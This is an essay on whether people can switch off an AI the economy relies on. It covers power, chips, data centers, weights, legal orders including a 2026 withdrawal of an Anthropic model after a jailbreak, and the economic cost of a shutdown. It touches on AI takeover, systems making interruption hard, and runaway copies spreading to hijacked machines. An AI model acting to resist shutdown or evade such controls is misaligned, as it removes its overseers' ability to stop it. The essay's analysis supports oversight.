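# Whether human control of power, chips and data centers constrains an AI the economy depends on

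## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. Data centers get their electricity from power plants. People own and run all of these, so they can in principle stop an AI system by withholding something it needs. The harder question is whether that ability would still give people much control once AI did a large share of an economy's paid work. The answer matters to a regulator deciding whether a shutdown order is a real safeguard, and to a board member whose company has promised that it can withdraw a product.

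One side of the dispute claims that people can always cut an AI's power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". The article raises an engineering objection that no single plug exists, because companies can turn off individual servers but a strong AI system runs across many computers at once. The opposing claim is that people could cut the power but probably no one would, because by then people would depend on AI too much.

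### Where the two claims come from

Both claims are older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer, made an early case for the second in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a mock-solemn letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863. Butler held that people and machines relied on each other. Machines needed people to feed them, mend them and above all build them, and he thought this would stay true until machines could reproduce in some way then hard to imagine. He nevertheless called for the destruction of every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because people who refuse to destroy all machinery show only that they find it useful, which doesn't mean that it controls them.

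Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon*, where an invented author argues the case at length. The chapter *The Machines* (1872) first gives the opposing view, that machines exist only because they serve and that people will scrap any machine that stops serving. It replies that "they serve that they may rule". This happens through ordinary competition among people. Anyone who neglects machines or makes do with worse ones falls behind those who do not, so everyone keeps building, even if no machine wants anything. Butler's author then imagines people stripped of every machine, all machine-made food and all mechanical knowledge, and says they would be extinct in six weeks. He draws the fairly moderate conclusion that, since people cannot destroy all machinery, they should destroy as much of it as they can spare.

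The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned the power switch in a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that if machines came to think better than people, people might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but humanity would still feel greatly humbled. He made this concession in passing, and did not argue that the switch would work or ask what people would lose by using it. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon* for how this might happen.

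*Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995) states the dependence claim most bluntly. Its author, who used the name FC, threatened to send a bomb unless a newspaper published the manuscript, and The Washington Post printed it that September. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy named the author as Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people, and called his actions murderous, but saw some merit in the reasoning in that passage.

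Kaczynski's passage assumes machines that can do everything better than people can. People let the machines make more and more decisions because those decisions bring better results, though nobody deliberately hands over power and the machines do not seize it. Eventually the choices that keep society running are too complex for any person to make intelligently. People then depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kaczynski also considered the case in which people keep control of the machines. Ordinary people might then control a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems and would no longer need anyone else's work.

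"Suicide" describes an extreme case in which every machine is turned off permanently and nobody is left who could do the work. Butler's six weeks assumed even more, because he also took away the knowledge of how to rebuild. A real shutdown might cover one product for one weekend. Most cases that a regulator or a board will face fall between a nuisance and a catastrophe, and neither claim helps them judge how severe a given case is.

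### Five terms

A restaurant illustrates all five terms. *Formal control* is the legal right or physical ability to withhold power, chips, data centers or permission to operate. The restaurant's owner has formal control over the kitchen because the owner can fire the cook and lock the door tonight.

*Leverage* is the ability to change what another party does by being able to withhold something it needs or to harm it. The owner can get the cook to work on Sunday because the cook needs the wages. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) similarly divides human leverage over AI into the AI's dependence on what people supply and the harm people could do to it if cooperation failed. Two parties can have leverage over each other at the same time. On the eve of a large wedding party, the cook can ask for a raise and will probably get it, although the owner's formal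 control hasn't changed.

A supplier is *indispensable* when its loss would be very costly and nothing else could replace it in the time available. The time matters as much as the cost. A wedding cook, for example, is indispensable on the day but can be replaced by the end of the season. Over decades, a whole class of workers can become replaceable. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

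A *fallback* is whatever would do the work if an AI were withdrawn: an older version, a rival model, ordinary software or people. If a restaurant lost its chef before a wedding, an assistant who had already cooked the menu would be a much better fallback than someone who had never seen the kitchen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation without a workable fallback can keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene. The paper suggests maintaining independent backup systems, preserving staff expertise and practising the switch to a fallback.

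*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI's goals match those of the people it affects. If one cook wants the guests to eat well and another wants to win a prize at the owner's expense, both make dinner, and on most evenings the owner could not tell them apart. Mohseni measures alignment with a number, α, between 0 and 1. In his model, the AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff, so at α = 0 the AI leaves resources to people only as payment for what they provide. Mohseni uses "goals" to mean what a system reliably does, which implies no view about its inner life. Alignment determines how much leverage people need, because they have less reason to threaten an AI that already wants what they want.

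### What "the AI" refers to

Butler complained in *The Machines* that people give a complicated machine one name and then take it for one thing, when it is really "a city or society". People can make the same mistake with "the AI". The term can mean one model, a trained program that a company may run as thousands of copies on many computers. The company can withdraw the model unless it has published the files for anyone to download, and customers can often go back to an older version or move to a rival.

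"An AI the economy depends on" can also mean all the models of one company. A court order, a bankruptcy or a security breach might make them all unavailable at once, so the company's older versions could not serve as a fallback. Rival models might, if their makers have enough spare chips to take on the extra customers.

"An AI" can also mean all AI together, which Mohseni calls the AI population, meaning every system in use at a given time, including copies and variants. In that case, the only fallbacks are ordinary software and people.

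The more AI a shutdown would cover, the more the economy depends on what would be shut down, and the less control anyone has over it. A company's board can withdraw one model, and most of its customers will cope. No single board or government can withdraw all AI, which is the shutdown that would do the most damage. People who call a shutdown easy are usually generalizing from one company's product. People who call it unthinkable have the whole economy in mind, and they wrongly apply their conclusion to whichever model is under discussion. An economy that can't do without AI can still do without any particular model.

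Butler made a related point when he wrote that machines bear no malice towards a man who destroys a whole race of them, provided he builds a better one. It is easier to replace a machine than to remove it without a replacement. A company that replaces its model every few months gets plenty of practice at switching models off, but none at operating without one.

Even with a single model, an assessor has to specify what is supposed to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. Other systems may continue the work, and people may already have acted on the model's output. For example, a bank that disconnects a faulty lending model still holds the loans it made using that model.

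### Can people stop it, would they, and does the prospect matter?

People who argue about the off switch are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether people can switch the AI off, whether they would, or whether the prospect of a shutdown changes what the AI or its owners do in the meantime.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. An operator can disconnect a model that runs on known machines, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. They add that anyone relying on the off switch assumes that somebody will identify the danger in time, that the activity sits in components people can reach, and that stopping it will not create a greater hazard. The first two assumptions concern people's ability to stop the system and the third concerns their willingness, so a safeguard can pass every technical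 test and still go unused.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts a meeting at which officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked a version of the first question. The post lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug. One is redundancy. If a service has spare copies in several places, an operator has more sites to find and cut off. Another is dependence, which gives other people a reason to resist a shutdown because it would damage something they value, whether a livelihood or only a comfort. The post therefore asks who "we" are. A minister may be willing to stop a system that a hospital manager in the same country would fight to keep.

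The third question is about leverage, and the answers to the other two do not settle it. A regulator who would never order a shutdown can still get results if the company believes otherwise. But a shutdown that will happen whatever anyone does gives nobody a reason to behave better. The prospect of a shutdown can also change behaviour for the worse. According to the post, any system or designer that wants to avoid interruption has an incentive to make interruption difficult. Engineers already make interruption difficult for innocent reasons, since customers want a service that survives a power failure, and a service built to survive accidental failures will survive some deliberate ones.

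The post treats an AI's motive to avoid being switched off separately from the mechanics of unplugging it. This distinction is useful in practice because even a system with no motives, such as an old payroll program, can be nearly impossible to remove.

### Why neither revenue nor ownership is power

Suppose that AI brings in a third of a country's business revenue. Customers pay the companies that run the systems, and those companies' managers decide how to use the money. The AI has no money to spend unless someone gives it an account and the authority to use it. Similarly, the owner of a toll bridge that brings in most of a town's income may gain a good deal of influence over the town, but the bridge itself gains none. Mohseni likewise treats the people who control AI as the party everyone else has to bargain with, if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. In that case, α stands for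 how much those people care about everyone else. This is close to the second case in the passage that Joy reprinted, where the machines obey and the people who command them are the problem.

Revenue still matters indirectly. It gives the owners a reason to resist a shutdown and the money to pay lawyers and lobbyists, and it gives employees, shareholders and tax authorities a stake in the outcome. To hold power of its own, an AI would also have to pursue goals that differ from its owners' and be able to withhold its work or steer money and people towards those goals.

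Revenue is also a poor guide to how badly people would miss something. Water is a small part of a household's budget, but no household lasts long without it. A system that places advertisements might earn billions yet stop for a month with little harm to anyone but its owners and their clients.

Ownership of the machines has limits of a different kind. A data center owner who cuts off an AI loses the income from it, and if the work can move to another data center, the cutoff may have little other effect. Mohseni proves that when an AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups of people, each group ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input, because the sellers undercut one another. The only exception is a *chokepoint*, an input that the AI can get from just one supplier or from one group acting together. Real data centers differ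 in their chips, location and power contracts, so an owner probably has somewhat more leverage than the proof allows, at least for as long as a move would take. A government that wants a system stopped will also usually have to work through the owners, who know where the machines are and control access to them.

Someone assessing a particular case can take the remaining steps in order. The first is to list who can cut the system off, by what means and how fast, and the second is to estimate what would be lost if they did. Bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide what they gain by agreeing, then helps to show who has the stronger position, and the history of groups that others could not do without provides a check on the answer. The next step is to identify the people who would oppose a shutdown without being asked and those whom an AI might win over. Unprompted opposition is one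 route to gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that nobody planned. How long any leverage lasts depends on how much AI still needs human work and how close it is to a self-sufficient population, one that could maintain and copy itself without people. The last step is to maintain the ability to switch the system off.

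## Listing who can cut off an AI, by what means and how fast

A running AI model needs electricity, chips, a data center (or a rented account in one) and its weights, the file of billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. In the longer run, the model also needs factories that make more chips, and the company that offers it needs legal permission. For each of these, an assessor should find out who controls it, how easily another supplier could step in, how soon withholding it would stop the AI, and which copies would keep running anyway.

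| Layer | Who holds it | How soon withholding it works | What it fails to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators, many in any large country | At once, or when on-site batteries and fuel run out | Sites with their own power plants; copies elsewhere |
| Data centers and cloud accounts | Building owners and a small number of large cloud companies | Minutes to hours | Copies on another provider's machines |
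| Chips | Whoever bought them; designers and governments control only new sales | Months | Chips already in use |
| Chip factories and their equipment | Dozens of advanced factories and very few equipment makers | Years | Every chip already made |
| Model weights | The developer, unless it has published them | Hours, if nobody else has a copy | Downloaded or stolen copies |
| Legal permission | Governments, over companies within their reach | Hours for an emergency order, months for an ordinary rule | Foreign developers and anyone willing to break the law |

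### Electricity, data centers and cloud accounts

Cutting the power is the fastest and least selective method. But data centers have batteries and backup generators, so a cut at the substation may not stop the machines until the fuel runs out. Some sites also have their own power plants.

Energy policy can unintentionally make it harder to cut off an AI's power. In Ireland, data centers used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, according to Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. The Irish regulator now requires each new data center to provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power it asks to draw from the grid. This protects other users when supply is short. But where the new capacity stands next to the data center, the grid operator can no longer cut the site's power on its own. A government that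 wants to be able to do so also needs authority over the generators.

Cutting power to a data center stops everything running in it. Marciniak points out that data centers handle storage, streaming and financial services as well as AI. The building's owner, or the cloud company that rents out its computers, can instead close one customer's account while other customers' systems, such as a bank's, keep running.

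The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most capable ("frontier") AI models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Within each country, though, several cloud companies compete, and a developer can use more than one. The American company Anthropic, for example, offered its Claude Fable 5 model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on its own platform, so none of the three could have taken it off the market alone. But Amazon was Anthropic's main cloud provider, and losing its machines would presumably have left Anthropic short of capacity for some time.

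### Chips and the factories that make them

A chip's designer and the government that licensed its export have little control over it after the sale. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) addressed data centers that already had advanced chips. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, operators who otherwise follow the export rules need not stop using or servicing those chips.

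A remote switch inside each chip would change this, but it is a long way off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded some three dozen ways of restricting AI by how ready the technology was. It graded controls built into chips "low", meaning that not even working prototypes existed. It graded data center controls, such as switches that turn chips off and limits on the connections between them, "high", meaning that no technical obstacle stood in the way. In practice, then, the data center's operator controls the off switch for its chips.

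Further up the supply chain there are fewer suppliers, but withholding supplies takes much longer to have an effect. Dozens of advanced factories make the chips that matter for AI, and they depend on equipment that very few companies can build. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial seller of the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett and colleagues propose using this bottleneck for a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. These factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rival states could check from satellite images and electricity use that they had stopped, without having to inspect what existing chips were doing.

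A moratorium would limit the growth of AI computing power but take nothing away from an AI that is already running. The paper cites forecasts from 2025 that this computing power would rise tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If those forecasts are right, a halt at the start would mean that after two years the world had about a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The paper suggests that an early enough moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps even without rules on existing chips or on research. That seems optimistic, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and the paper warns that unmonitored chips would pose a risk if algorithms kept improving.

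An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI developers narrowed despite three years of American limits on chip and equipment sales. This is only weak evidence against a global moratorium, because the limits denied chips to one country while factories elsewhere kept making them, but it is stronger evidence against any plan that expects quick results from one government acting alone.

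### Weights that anyone can download

A developer cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Models that anyone can download, known as open-weight models, are now widely used. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. That figure probably overstates their share across the economy, because OpenRouter's customers aren't typical.

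At least one of these models, which nobody can recall, can now sometimes carry out a complete intrusion into a weakly defended network. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test in which the model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, but the testers had turned off some of those models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability.

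A downloaded model still needs a computer with enough memory to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), which take up more than a terabyte of memory even when compressed, so no ordinary laptop can run it. A government could therefore still act against large downloadable models through the data centers on its own territory, though it would have to find the copies one by one and could do nothing about those abroad. It would have no practical way to cut off smaller models that fit on a personal computer.

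Using a shutdown power can push people towards open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to keep such models in case they lose access to American ones. If enough customers follow that advice, a government that often withdraws private models will have less of its economy running on models it can withdraw.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has tested its legal power to cut off an AI, using it against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic took both offline worldwide.

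The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called.

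Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The company let the deadline pass. A letter from the Commerce Department then arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

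The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. It did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. The company's other models stayed online.

The Commerce Department could move this fast because it used an "is informed" letter. As Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without a public comment period. Officials had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

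It is much less clear whether the law allowed the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies had relied on for the view that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. Anthropic objected but complied. Another company might have asked a judge to suspend the order first, so officials can't count on the same speed next time.

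The two sides also disagreed about whether there was an emergency. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code.

On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. AP reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) that Mythos 5 remained available only to American organisations the government had approved.

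An order with legal force removed a leading model worldwide in under five hours, after persuasion and a telephoned deadline had failed. This is good evidence that a government can stop a company's newest product when the company is willing to obey, but little evidence about an AI that an economy depends on. Fable 5 had been public for three days, hardly long enough for customers to reorganise their work around it, and they could go back to the older Claude models they had used the week before. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude, covered in the next section, is a better guide to what it takes to remove a system already in use. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 resisted, and because Anthropic stopped offering the models itself, the episode did not test whether cutting off power, computers or chips would have worked.

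Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access with no warning and no remedy under their contracts. A hospital in Canada or a ministry in Britain that relies on an American model should list the US Commerce Department, along with its supplier and its own regulator, among those who can cut off its access.

### Other legal powers in the United States and Europe

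Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process in which the government could vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The letter gave companies more reason to take part. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted in October that the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. The conditions under which the US government would block a model are secret, so an assessor can't look them up.

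Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A provider that wants to keep its European customers will probably comply, but a restriction on the European market does not stop the model from running in an American data center for customers elsewhere.

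A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also extended the country's chip controls to remote use. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries' data centers without importing them, and BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to close that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million on an official scale of chip performance, equal to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

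Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This penalty mainly affects future shipments, so it should worry an operator that plans to expand but may not worry one that already has all the chips it wants. The same rule formally removed an export category for model weights that the previous administration had created in January 2025, so American controls now concentrate on chips.

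### Actions short of a shutdown

Most problems with an AI do not call for removing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes several milder measures used when Fable 5 returned.

A company can limit who uses a model or how much they use it. For the first week, most Fable 5 subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on the model. Anthropic presented this limit as part of its subscription terms, but a company could ration a risky model in the same way.

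Anthropic can also block particular tasks. It screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests and block the answers. To get Fable 5 back online, it trained a new classifier that stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. A company can switch all requests to an older model in the same way if it has kept that model running.

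Retraining the model itself is a more extensive change and usually takes longer. Anthropic avoided it in June by retraining only the filter around the model, but that fix and the government's review still took more than two weeks in total. Suspending one model while leaving a company's other products online is the last step before a wider shutdown.

More precise measures depend more on the developer. A utility can cut off power to a building without an AI company's cooperation, but only the developer can retrain a filter or send requests to an older model. Someone also has to build the precise tools in advance. In June, officials asked for a ban on foreign users, but the result was a shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A regulator who wants to be able to bar one task or one group of users should ask for a demonstration that this works before it is needed.

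### Shutting down AI in an emergency

An emergency is different because the developer may have lost control of the system or be unable to act in time. Barnett and colleagues list what governments would need in that case. If the AI runs only in data centers, shutting it down is technically fairly simple, provided the authorities know which ones. They might trace it through its network addresses. Barnett and colleagues concede that if copies have spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, finding them all could be "effectively impossible".

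Several of the proposals would therefore slow the spread. Cloud companies, banks and online job platforms could check that each customer is a real, identifiable person, which would make it harder for a runaway system to rent computers or hire people. Governments could look for security holes before an AI exploits them. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have automatic breakers, so one failure does not set off others.

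For an AI that has already spread widely, the paper suggests research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and deploying cyber weapons. It says all three may fail. They would also harm people who had nothing to do with the AI. A regional blackout, for example, would cut power to hospitals and water pumps as well as computers, so a government would have to be very sure of the danger before trying any of these methods.

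Foreign states also belong on an assessor's list. Barnett and colleagues review a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that relies on governments threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. A rival state has no legal right to switch off a data center, but it may be able to, and the timing would not suit the people who depend on the service.

Nearly all these measures depend on somebody knowing where the chips are. The paper rated two measures as technically ready in 2025, tracking new shipments through manufacturers and distributors and regularly inspecting data centers. It urged governments to start tracking chips internationally soon because delay makes the job harder.

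## Estimating what it would cost to switch the AI off

A regulator who knows how to cut off an AI still has to judge whether doing so would cause more harm than leaving it on. The AI's revenue is usually the wrong measure of the harm from cutting it off, but it is the easiest figure to find, because companies publish it, and economists have a respectable argument for using it.

### When sales measure an industry's importance

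In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about economies with competitive markets and no waste. If one industry becomes slightly less productive, total output falls in proportion to the industry's sales:

change in total output (%) ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the industry's productivity (%)

Baqaee (2025) uses oil as an example in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*. Oil sales are normally around 2% of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year), so if oil producers get 1% less out of the same inputs, total output falls by about 0.02%.

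The theorem works because the price in a competitive market reflects what the last unit is worth. Buyers keep buying until one more unit is worth only what it costs, so if a few units disappear, the loss is about equal to their price. For a change this small, it doesn't matter how complicated the supply chains are or how easily buyers could find a substitute.

Switching the AI off would remove far more than the last few units of its output. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares the retailer Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so they are equally important under Hulten's formula. But if Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere, while most machines that use electricity can't run on anything else.

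Baqaee and Farhi correct the formula by accounting for how an industry's sales change as its output falls. When buyers can't easily do without a product, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so they spend a larger share of their income on it. Each further loss of output then does more damage than the one before. A better estimate therefore uses the average of the industry's sales share before and after the shock.

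The estimated loss from the oil crises of the 1970s depends heavily on whether the calculation uses oil's share of world GDP before the crises or an average that includes its later rise. The price of a barrel rose from $3.50 in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, and spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13% below its trend. Using the 1972 share, the loss is 0.23% of world output (1.8% × 13%). Using the average of the 1972 and 1979 shares, 4.7%, it is 0.61%, almost three times as much.

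In their model of the American economy, a large fall in oil and gas production also does much more harm than an equal fall in retail trade, although the two industries have similar sales. This is partly because nearly every other industry uses oil and gas. Oil and gas producers also buy relatively little from other industries, so diverting supplies to them does not raise production much. AI would share the first trait if most industries came to use it, and the second if the shortage were of chips, which nobody can make quickly.

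Hulten's formula tends to understate the damage from losing a whole industry, because other industries can't easily replace it, and to overstate the damage from losing one firm, because its competitors usually sell similar things. For the same reasons, an estimate based on revenue will probably understate the damage from losing all AI and overstate the damage from withdrawing one company's models.

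Losing a supplier raises a firm's costs. Baqaee describes research on Belgian manufacturers, whose unit costs rose by around 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers that disappeared. The increase lasted at least three years.

AI's share of sales could shrink even as people rely on it more. Between 1948 and 2014, American industries with fast productivity growth tended to lose sales share to slower ones, because their products became cheaper and people could not use them in place of everything else. If AI work gets cheaper in the same way, firms may spend a smaller share of their budgets on it each year while more of their work comes to depend on it, and that share would jump only after the supply had failed.

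That makes the corrected formula hard to use before a shutdown, because nobody can yet observe the sales share afterward. An assessor can learn more by asking what would do the AI's work instead.

### A working formula

For each use of an AI, the cost of losing it is roughly:

value per year × share of the work the fallback cannot do × years until replacement + switching costs

The assessor then adds up the costs across all uses. "Value" means what the work is worth, which can be far more than the AI's price. "Years until replacement" means the time from the cutoff until something else does the work as well as before. Switching costs are one-off expenses such as rebuilding software and retraining staff.

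Suppose AI does 10% of an economy's output. The numbers below are illustrative, not forecasts, and leave out switching costs.

| What people switch off | Share of output affected | Fallback | Share the fallback cannot do | Time until replacement | Cost (% of one year's GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest version of every model | 10% | Older versions | 10% | 3 months | 0.25% |
| All models from one large company | 4% | Rival models | 20% | 6 months | 0.4% |
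| All AI | 10% | People and ordinary software | 60% | 18 months | 9% |

In both scenarios, AI does 10% of output. Returning to older versions leaves 10% of that work undone for the 0.25 years it takes to replace the lost AI, which costs 10% × 10% × 0.25, or 0.25% of a year's GDP. Losing all AI leaves 60% of the work undone, and replacement takes 1.5 years. Output is 6% lower during that time, which costs 10% × 60% × 1.5, or 9% of a year's GDP. The second loss is 36 times the first because six times as much work goes undone for six times as long.

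An assessor with limited time should therefore study the fallback rather than AI's exact share of the economy. If people could do 70% of the work instead of 40%, the cost of losing all AI would fall from 9% to 4.5%. If a replacement instead took six months rather than eighteen, the cost would fall from 9% to 3%.

The share of the AI's work that a fallback could take over is also the easiest number to get wrong, and only a trial without the AI gives a reliable figure. A rival model that can do 90% of a firm's work is no help if its maker has no spare chips to run it on. Staff who did the work by hand five years ago may have left or forgotten how.

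The estimated loss also depends on what the people who take over the AI's work were doing before. In the last row of the table, they do 4% of the economy's output by hand. If they were all unemployed before, the estimate remains 9%. If they all left jobs that produced just as much, the economy would lose another 4% of output for eighteen months, and the total would reach 15%, the same as with no fallback. The true figure would probably lie in between, because employers would first move people from less urgent work.

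An annual average can hide the uses where time matters most. If an ambulance service loses its dispatch software for an hour, patients may die, but that hour is a tiny fraction of a year in the formula. For such uses, the assessor should ask whether the fallback would be working within minutes, and apply the formula only to the other uses.

Adding up the value of the AI's uses also assumes that a failure in one does not stop the others. If a factory closes because its supplier's ordering system is down, the loss is larger than the value of the ordering system's work. Economists argued over this problem in 2022, when Germany faced losing its largest gas supplier.

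### What happened when Germany lost Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it supplied about 55% of Germany's gas and close to a third of all the energy Germany used. All of Germany's energy imports in 2021 cost only about €80 billion, or around 2% of GDP, according to a VoxEU column.

On 7 March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* that suddenly ending Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of GDP in the short run. They called the likely effects "substantial but manageable", since the economy had shrunk by more, 4.5%, in the pandemic year of 2020.

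Much of German industry expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to use mathematical models that didn't really work. *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (Krebs, 2022) estimated a loss of 3.2% to 8% of GDP in its main scenario, an embargo starting in May 2022. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations gave figures from 6% to 12%, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). Moll and Schularick had worked on the March forecast.

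The two sides disagreed mainly about how easily Germans could replace gas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much buyers change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If the elasticity is zero, inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a factory with 20% less gas makes 20% less of everything. Moll and colleagues show that even a little flexibility greatly reduces the loss. In a simple model of the whole economy with an elasticity of 0.05, losing 20% of the gas lowers output by only 2.7%.

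This reassurance depends on the size of the cut. A standard model of this kind reproduces the 2.7% figure if gas accounts for about 1% of production. With the same share and elasticity, losing half the gas lowers output by about 36%, and losing all of it lowers output to zero. People would find more substitutes over time, so the model exaggerates the damage from a long cutoff. But an economy may still cope very badly with losing most of an input, even if it can easily manage without a fifth of it.

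Russia, not Germany, cut the gas supply. It reduced the flow through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40% of capacity in June 2022, then to about 20%, and stopped it on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. German GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

Germany bought gas from other countries, including American gas that arrived by ship at Dutch ports. It also used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Russia had supplied about 55% of Germany's gas, so other sources must have replaced roughly 35 percentage points, and lower use made up the remaining 20.

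The shutdowns did not spread through the economy as Brudermüller had feared. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole hardly changed. Manufacturers could import gas-intensive products that German plants had stopped making. In comments on the paper, the economist Tarek Hassan thought the cutoff might have been a major shock for BASF but not for the whole economy.

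These results support the March forecast, but they do not measure the cost exactly, because we can't tell from Germany's actual growth how much faster it would have grown with Russian gas. Krebs also studied a cutoff in May, whereas Germany got several more months to fill its gas stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that if imports had stopped at the end of March, the stores would still have been about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of the actual 65% or so. This assumes that Germans would have used the same amount of gas either way.

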